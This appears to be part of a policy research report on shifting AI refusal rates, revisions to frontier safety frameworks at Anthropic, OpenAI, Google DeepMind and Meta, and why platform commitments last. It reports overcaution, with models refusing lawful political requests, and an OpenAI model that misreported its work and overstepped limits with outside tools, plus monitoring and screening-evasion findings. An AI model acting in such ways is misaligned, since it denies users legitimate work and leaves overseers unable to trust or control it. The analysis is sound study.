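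Refusals moved the other way in an older line of Claude models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent 726 requests to four models, each from a different company. The requests were designed to draw out harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior, and half of them included an image. The researchers later sent the same requests to a newer model from each company. Human raters gave the answers more than 82,000 harm ratings in all.

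| Company | Older model | Newer model | Change in outright refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Substantially fewer |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Substantially fewer |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | Slightly fewer |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | More |

The newer GPT and Claude models also gave harmful answers to a larger share of the requests, which is consistent with looser thresholds, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Ford and colleagues report a rise of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, but their rates for the individual models imply rises of about 21 percentage points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude. They also used 17 raters for the first group of models and 12 for the second, so some of the difference could be due to stricter judgments by the second group of raters. Because every request was an attempt to cause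 trouble, the study can't show whether the newer models also refused fewer harmless requests.

These results are compatible with RefusalBench's. Claude Sonnet refused less between versions 3.5 and 4.5 on general misuse, and Claude Opus refused more between 4.6 and 4.7 on protein design. The direction of change depends on the topic and the version, so neither study supports a general claim that Claude is getting stricter or more permissive.

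### Fewer refusals on controversial politics

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that promotes free expression, has tested chatbots on lawful but controversial requests since early 2024. A typical request is for a Facebook post for or against letting transgender people compete in women's sports. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a summary of the first test on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that most of the chatbots refused more than 40% of the requests. The think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, told Big Think that the test used 268 prompts and that most models had become less restrictive when his team ran it again about a year later.

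For a larger report that October, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) put 64 prompts to each of eight models. Refusals were again less common than in 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most willing to answer, and Alibaba's was the least willing.

This is the best evidence that assistants' thresholds on political speech loosened across several companies. It fits OpenAI's February 2025 promise to treat fewer ideas as off limits and Meta's report that refusals on debated topics fell from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2% with Llama 4. But the October report describes the 2024 test only as a "similar exercise", so different prompts may explain part of the fall between the two tests. Some models also steered users toward a different answer without refusing, which a refusal rate doesn't count.

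The think tank had already seen signs of more openness by April 2025, so President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" can't have started the trend. His election in November 2024 could have contributed, as could two years of complaints from users. The tests can't separate these two explanations, because both would be expected to produce the same change at about the same time.

### What a refusal costs the company

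Companies might loosen an assistant because refusals drive users away, which would raise *B*, the cost of blocking a harmless request. Testing this experimentally is awkward because the company would have to answer some risky requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from old conversations. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared what users did after refusals with what they did after answers, adjusting for the content and riskiness of their requests.

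Kireyev used two large public collections of conversations covering 15 models. He had enough data for precise estimates for 13 pairings of a model with a group of users. In seven of these, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimates adjust for the fact that people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner even when they get an answer. For Koala-13b, a small open model, this adjustment reduced the estimated effect from 21 points to about 3.

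The effect of a refusal on whether users continue the conversation also depends on who the users are. With GPT-4o, a refusal reduced continuation by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky requests. Among GPT-3.5 users, refusals appeared to increase continuation, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. When these users did continue after a refusal, they repeated the refused request or pushed harder 78% of the time.

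These effects give companies a reason to refuse less, but possibly not a strong one. If an assistant refuses 2% of conversations and each refusal makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to continue, the company loses about two users per 1,000 conversations. The loss would be much greater in a field like biology, where a strict filter can stop most of a customer's work.

The study has important limits as a measure of commercial pressure. It records whether someone continues a conversation, not whether they cancel a subscription or choose a rival the next day. The users came from research-oriented websites, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study also counts refusals of harmful requests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of over-refusal. Across three dated versions of GPT-4, the estimated drop in continued conversations after a refusal shrank from 17 points for the March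 2023 version to 10 for the January 2024 one. Kireyev therefore advises companies to measure the effect on their own users regularly.

### Refusing to criticize repressive governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looks for signs of government pressure in ten models from six companies, including Meta, which funds the Board. In March 2026 its staff asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including Japan and the United States, do not. The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

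Models varied widely around this average. xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both restrictive and permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% for restrictive places and none for permissive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%. Claude refused all five requests for a flyer against China's president, Xi Jinping, sometimes with the explanation that it wouldn't criticize any political leader, but it wrote all five against President Trump.

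The Board sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal, so the models were not just following the law where the user was. Foreign laws may not explain the difference either, since Taiwan protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. This suggests that some models treat disputes involving China as sensitive regardless of local law. They may have learned this from training data, or the companies may have trained them to be careful about protesters' safety.

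The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. When it asked for opinions or for material about violence, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of places. But the models were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments and that users should not protest against the restrictive ones, often because of the risk to protesters. Repeating the same requests later could show whether any threshold has moved, which a single test like this can't.

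Chinese models are a more promising place to look for government influence because the government has published its requirements. Since August 15, 2023, China has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that harms the nation's image. Regulators check how models answer sensitive questions, and companies that break the rules face penalties. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused less than 3% of the time.

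Pan and Xu tested several innocent explanations. If Chinese training data were the whole cause, the Chinese models should answer much more openly in English, but switching languages made less difference than switching to a model from another country. If the Chinese models were weaker or more cautious in general, they should also refuse harmless questions, but the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

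The study allows a rough before-and-after comparison. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused 10% of the questions, while the three released later refused 32% to 60%. The rules may explain the difference, but the models also came from different developers, and ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness. A better test would compare the same developer's models before and after the rules.

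Pan and Xu warn that their study "does not establish a causal linkage" between regulation and refusals. But government pressure is very probably part of the explanation, because a law requires restriction, an agency enforces it, and there is a large gap in refusals on exactly the subjects the law covers. A two-week rise in refusals about Israel has no such support, so it is much weaker evidence of external pressure.

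### What an audit has to hold fixed

An audit can mistake a change in its own method for a change in the model. The main things to keep the same are these:

| Hold fixed | How a change could mislead |
|---|---|
| Wording of the requests | Milder questions would make the model look more permissive |
| System prompt | In Weidener and colleagues' check, four alternative wordings moved refusal rates by 27 to 87 points for the models from companies other than Anthropic |
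| Settings and filters | The Oversight Board turned off the cloud providers' extra filters, so a later test with them on could find more refusals |
| Judge and definition of refusal | Kireyev's two automated judges disagreed on 11% of answers |
| Number of attempts | An article GPT-4.1 refuses 75% of the time can still pass in a single attempt |

The judge can give misleading results even if nobody changes it. AI Watchman identifies most refusals using a list of phrases, such as "I cannot repeat", that the researchers compiled from each model's first round of answers. If a company later trains the model to decline in different words, refusals will appear to fall. Counting only refusals also misses false answers. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. To catch such cases, people should regularly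 read a sample of the answers the system counts as acceptable.

The same request can also change in meaning over time. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat some articles because they described events after its training data ended. A newer model may repeat them because it knows about those events, even if its harm threshold has not changed. Public requests can end up in training data too, so a model may learn to handle the test without changing its behavior elsewhere. An auditor can guard against this by keeping some requests secret and adding new ones alongside the old.

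Testing the old and new versions on both dates would show whether a new release or a silent change altered the refusal rate. Suppose the old version refuses 30% of requests in March. If both the old version and its replacement refuse 40% in September, the company has probably changed something that affects both, such as a filter. If the old version still refuses 30% and only the new one refuses 40%, the change came with the release. AI Watchman and RefusalBench each cover part of this design. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so an auditor has to save the earlier answers before then.

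The requests should include both harmful and harmless ones, because calculating *c* and *d′* requires both. Most of the audits here used only one kind, so they can't test whether pressure moves *c* without changing *d′*. RefusalBench has a graded set, but Claude recognized its most dangerous requests too easily. It would need requests that are harder to recognize, which the model sometimes gets wrong.

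Small samples also limit what an audit can detect. If the true refusal rate is 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points with ten independent answers and about 3 with 1,000. Asking the same ten questions 100 times each measures the refusal rate on those questions precisely but provides little information about the rest of the topic, so an auditor needs many questions as well as many attempts.

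AI Watchman, RefusalBench and the Oversight Board's test all accessed the models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that most people use. An app adds its own system prompt and filters and may treat users differently by age. These audits would probably have missed OpenAI's stricter rules for teenagers, one of the best-documented changes at any AI company. Detecting that kind of change would require sending the same requests from adult and teenage test accounts in the app.

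## How safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities have been rewritten

Audits show what an assistant refuses now, but frontier safety frameworks mostly concern models a company has not built yet, so for long periods the text is the only evidence. The largest developers have published several versions since 2023, and comparing them shows which promises the companies dropped or qualified before they had to keep them.

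### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models until the safeguards caught up.

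Only the lower levels had much detail, so Anthropic had promised to stop at a threshold it had not yet defined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

Over the next two years Anthropic made several requirements more flexible. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that this would prevent rushed tests and admitting that its latest round had finished three days late. It also gave up a sixfold safety margin in training scale between the models it tested and the dangerous level, because its methods could not measure such a margin reliably. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.

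In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop, leaving out all sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the sensible reason that the main biological danger was many people getting around the model's filters, and a rare insider who stole the weights would add little to it. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it, when it put ASL-3 safeguards into use.

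A footnote in the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. To do so, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The company now describes its old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, which overstates how firm it was.

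### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
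|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay in two competitive situations |
| Higher safety levels | Lists of required controls, to come later | A "strong argument" that risk is contained, recommended for all developers |
| Future safeguards | Requirements | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models |
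| Outside scrutiny | Advice from outside experts | Published external review in some cases |

The duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safety and delay until it has done so. When a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

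If Anthropic and a careless rival build highly capable models within a month of each other, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This is also when a pause would hurt the company most. Uncertainty also frees Anthropic from having to delay, because both duties to delay depend on strong evidence about other companies' secret projects, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack such evidence.

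Regardless of what its rivals do, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons, including its classifiers. The rewrite loosened the promises about more capable models, but not the threshold that an ordinary user meets. For models that could help create new kinds of biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry adopt security that can resist well-funded state hackers.

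The added rules make it harder for Anthropic to take a risky decision quietly, but none of them forbids such a decision. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important evidence, outside reviewers must examine an almost unredacted version. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of its rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must both approve.

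### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its influence over safety research and policy. Testing was also less conclusive than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The US government had become less interested in regulation. Some planned safeguards also looked impossible for one company to provide alone, because the strongest level of security in a RAND study would probably need help from national security agencies.

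Anthropic's competitive argument describes the matching problem unusually openly, but the company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". The earlier prediction was that companies would weaken their promises after a rival released a comparable product with fewer safeguards. Anthropic weakened its promises in anticipation of such a release.

This is the critics' main objection. A promise to pause is valuable mainly when rivals do not pause, because a company that stops only when everyone else is careful has given up very little. Anthropic had also benefited from the promise for more than two years, as employees, customers and policymakers believed it was the careful developer. The timing adds to the suspicion because on February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

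In its defense, Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. It could have looked better by defining ASL-4 so weakly that compliance was easy, but the policy would then have meant less. By its own account, it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it withdrew the promise before it applied rather than violating it. But the result is the same for anyone who had relied on a future pause, and the 2023 policy encouraged that reliance by using the word "commit".

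Pentagon pressure probably had little to do with the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, although version 3.0 took effect on the day Secretary Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military use. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the new roadmap's goals to February 19, so the work was under way before the ultimatum. The rewrite also did not change the two contract limits in dispute.

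### Definitions that moved as the models improved

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some revisions tightened it. In April the company gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it required itself to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also reduced the number of employees who can read the unredacted reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read them, and now Anthropic guarantees access to at least 200 employees. The company cited its growth and the need to protect very sensitive information.

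The changes to the capability thresholds are harder to classify. In version 3.0, a model reached the higher biological threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic raised the capability requirement, so that the model must be able to substitute for the scarce experts such a team would need, but lowered the harm requirement to weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic later used the new definition when it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this level, so the result does not establish whether the model would have reached the old threshold.

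The threshold for automated AI research changed more often. Under version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic said it meant progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9 times. To meet the threshold, it would have to grow 81 times (9 × 9) in a year.

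In July Anthropic settled another ambiguity by deciding that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown, because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back up, AI has doubled the rate of progress but nobody observes any acceleration. The new definition also compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace the company has seen without much help from AI. A fast period that Anthropic attributes to other causes can therefore raise the baseline for later periods.

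These clarifications address real ambiguities, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the company was defining the threshold while its own models approached it, and it had a large interest in how it was defined.

### A threshold met and a voluntary delay

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided a partial outside check on that definition by reviewing the August Risk Report with access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models on July 15 was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

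The disagreement was narrow. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, thought the threshold had probably not been crossed. Readers of the public report could not have assessed the disagreement themselves. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative. The company said that evidence could help other developers move faster.

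On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the share-sale filing, as quoted by Zinner, the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it has observed. Counting expected acceleration is more cautious because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is done.

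Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's plans for better security, fuller records of its own AI development, and outside review, but did not by itself require a pause. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Twenty days later, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

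Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it, but the company was under heavy pressure. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement about the risks Anthropic was taking, issued the day before its shares began trading and later signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, so their account of it is not neutral. More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the share sale. Several prominent safety researchers had also recently broken with the company.

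The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down, at least for six weeks, without a guarantee that its rivals will too. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster, and pausing may harm the company less than Anthropic assumed in its February rewrite.

Anthropic's own rule remains much weaker than the law it wants. Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

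### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

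The second version, of April 2025, kept two levels, High and Critical. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model with Critical capability needs them during development too. This version is simpler and separates what a model can do from how well the company controls it, which the old scores combined. It also replaces a scored limit on the remaining risk with a judgment about what is sufficient.

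The new version of OpenAI's framework stopped tracking persuasion and left it mainly to the company's ordinary usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. New evidence that persuasive models were not dangerous would probably have moved both companies in the same direction, so OpenAI's change looks more like a decision about which risks belonged in the document.

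The April 2025 version also added a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

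When nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's clause is, on paper, more cautious than Anthropic's. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has changed the situation, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it can establish that its rivals are careful or far behind. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met, so how cautious the clause is in practice depends heavily on how honestly OpenAI would apply them.

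### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause deployment or development if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before the right protections were ready, or to add measures that would keep the model from reaching that level. The February 2025 version described its protections as recommendations for the industry and said that whether Google adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made much the same change a year later and got far more attention for it, probably because it had originally promised more.

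Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, built the comparison into the threshold. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as the spread of a biological weapon, if it could not reduce the risk. A model that makes an attack no easier than an existing tool does would not reach the critical level. The threshold therefore rises when a rival releases something dangerous, so Meta needs no separate clause about competitors. The rule can also permit more each year without any change to its wording.

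### When comparing with rivals makes sense

All four companies rely to some extent on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other models already create. This measure is sound for some kinds of harm but not others.

Suppose a careless company's model raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by 2 percentage points, and attackers could use a second company's model equally well. If the second company also drops its safeguards, the total increase is 2.1 points. Its marginal risk is only 0.1 points, even though its model alone would have added 2. Keeping its safeguards would prevent little harm, so the comparison is correct on that narrow point.

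But the first company can say the same about the second. Each adds only 0.1 points given what the other is doing, but together they add 2.1. If both had kept their safeguards, they would have added almost nothing. A marginal calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed, which is a mistake if the rival would tighten its safeguards under pressure or is watching what others do. This assumption is most reasonable when the rival's model is open-weight, because nobody can recall the copies.

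The argument works much less well for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Two models that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster create a combined chance of 1.99%. The second adds nearly as much risk as the first, and the first company's recklessness is no excuse for it. Anthropic's competitive conditions cover the whole of catastrophic risk, including this kind, where the comparison is weakest. (Its worry about losing influence over the industry is a separate argument and could still apply.)

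Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten companies in turn each release a model that is only 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, the last model will be 63% riskier than the one they started from. A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent this. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small, but acknowledging those risks does not prevent it from releasing the model.

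### What the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

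Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which development would stop. A company that has not set a numerical limit can accept more risk without editing its framework, and outsiders cannot easily prove that it did.

The scores measure what companies write in their frameworks, so a company that promises a pause it would never carry out can score higher on that criterion than one that admits it would not pause. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, so it can't show whether adding Risk Reports made up for weakening the pause.

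The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct as well as their written policies. In the December 2025 edition, expert reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, which makes it a demanding judge of such plans. Its ranking of the companies is probably more useful than the grades, since a more lenient panel might raise all of them without changing the order.

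### A Critical model and a canceled one

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of the highest level in OpenAI's framework. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working attacks on them.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the company paused Astra about a month before release because the model triggered safety protocols. OpenAI set out its approach to Critical cyber capabilities before it announced the rating and released the model, with stronger protections, in early September.

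This order of events fits the rule, but OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it, and made money from the release. InfoQ notes that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, had become substantially less useful for monitoring what the model was doing, which complicates OpenAI's judgment. A company can compensate with other controls, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets it decide how much is enough, and that decision is much harder to check than whether it paused.

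At the end of the same month, OpenAI canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

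Neither fault was a dangerous capability that the 2025 framework tracks, so no capability threshold clearly required the decision. The faults matter in a model with Astra's hacking skills because safeguards that rely on the model following instructions are weaker if it ignores limits and then misreports what it did. OpenAI seems to have applied a stricter standard than the plainest reading of its framework requires.

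Canceling the model counts in OpenAI's favor, though the company gave up less than the headlines implied. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. Customers who give an assistant access to their email and files also have little use for one that exceeds its instructions and lies about it. After a summer of news stories about misbehaving AI agents, OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel.

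Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public. The objection became stronger when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after canceling 6.1. Whether OpenAI kept to its standard depends on how much more honest and obedient the new model was, but the 2025 framework set no minimum for either quality, so the company could cancel one model and release the next without committing to a threshold.

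Outside testing of biology risks led OpenAI to change GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The biosecurity group SecureBio received an early version in late October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that, with the separate filters turned off, the model rarely refused requests for help evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI corrected the weakness within about a week, supplying an updated version that refused all of the requests. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the weakness, but it would have left the filters as the only protection.

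### What best explains each change

| Change | Most likely cause | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, 2024 | Learning | It explained the problem and disclosed its lapse |
| Narrower ASL-3 security, 2025 | Learning and cost | Plausible reasoning, but just before the standard applied |
| OpenAI's and Google's competitive conditions, 2025 | Expected competition | The texts refer to other developers |
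| Anthropic's conditional pause, 2026 | Expected competition, made easier by vagueness | Its stated reasons, and the undefined higher levels |
| New AI research threshold, 2026 | Vagueness | Repeated clarifications of the same idea |
| GPT-6.1 Astra canceled, 2026 | Learning | Specific faults in OpenAI's own tests |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, 2026 | Learning and criticism | Rapid progress, protests and resignations at once |

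No official is known to have demanded any of the revisions in this table, though Anthropic cited the lack of federal action as a reason to promise less. By contrast, officials often asked platforms for particular changes to their rules on speech. One reason for the difference may be that few voters have an opinion about technical details such as a sixfold testing margin.

Vague thresholds did more damage than seemed likely in 2023. They were easy to announce, and easy to keep while models were weak. Once models became capable, the company had to interpret its own threshold, and by then it had more to lose from a strict interpretation than anyone else. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company clarified a threshold honestly or in the way that suited it.

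When a company redefines a threshold, a fairly inexpensive test can show whether it has clarified the threshold or loosened it. The company could have an outside reviewer such as METR judge the same model under both the old and new definitions, and publish both results. If the results agree, the change was a clarification. If the model crosses only the old threshold, the company has loosened it, whatever its reasons.

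## Which mechanisms have made commitments last

Publishing a model's result under both the old and the new definition would reveal a loosened threshold, but it would not stop the company from loosening it. A commitment lasts only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Most promises look durable until somebody has a reason to break them, so the relevant cases are those where keeping the promise began to hurt whoever made it.

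### Why the rules on child abuse material held

While the large American platforms were loosening other rules, none dropped its ban on sexual material involving children. That ban has four supports that the rules against misinformation lacked. The first is criminal law. Distributing the material or knowingly possessing it is a federal crime, and Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges. Companies must also report any such material they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the largest platforms risk fines of up to $1 million for repeatedly failing to do so.

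Shared tools make known images of child sexual abuse easy to detect. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, turns each known image into a digital fingerprint, and a platform can check every upload against a list of these fingerprints. It also helps that no party, advertiser or large group of users wants the material allowed.

The First Amendment protects most false statements, and nobody has to report them. A claim that looks false can also turn out to be plausible, as Facebook found with claims about the origin of COVID-19.

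Comparing these two subjects can't show which support matters most, because the four came as a package. Congress passed severe laws because almost everyone agreed, and companies could share a list of banned images because they agreed on what belonged in it. Other subjects separate the factors a little:

- **Copyright** has law without much agreement. Since 1998 American platforms have kept their protection from copyright suits only if they remove infringing posts when the owner complains. Many users resent these removals, yet the large platforms have all kept the rule. Liability can apparently sustain a rule that people dislike, at least when the potential plaintiffs are rich and persistent.
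- **Nudity** has neither a legal duty nor full agreement. Facebook and YouTube kept their bans, which suited advertisers. X, which had lost many of its advertisers, formally allowed consensual adult content in 2024.
- **Hate speech in Germany** had a law with large fines but, as Tonneau and colleagues found, no better enforcement on Twitter. A law does little if regulators mostly punish faulty paperwork.

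A European case also shows how much a commitment can depend on the details of the law. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover private messages, without a clear exception for scanning them for child abuse. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU because of the legal risk, even though its tools still worked and people still agreed that child abuse should be stopped. Google and Microsoft accepted the same risk and continued. Over the next 18 weeks, NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports from the EU. The EU passed a temporary exemption the following summer.

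Written rules have been more stable than their enforcement. Australia's online safety regulator found that the share of child abuse material that Twitter detected before anyone reported it fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company. The company said the share later recovered. American law requires platforms to report the child abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it. AI assistants have the same weakness. Grok produced sexual images of children for weeks while xAI's rules banned them.

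### What the Digital Services Act has prevented

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets companies choose most of their rules on lawful speech but requires them to follow set procedures. Platforms must tell users about any significant change to their terms. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year how their service could spread illegal content or harm elections, public health or children. They must repeat the assessment before introducing a feature likely to affect those risks seriously. They must also reduce the risks they find and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

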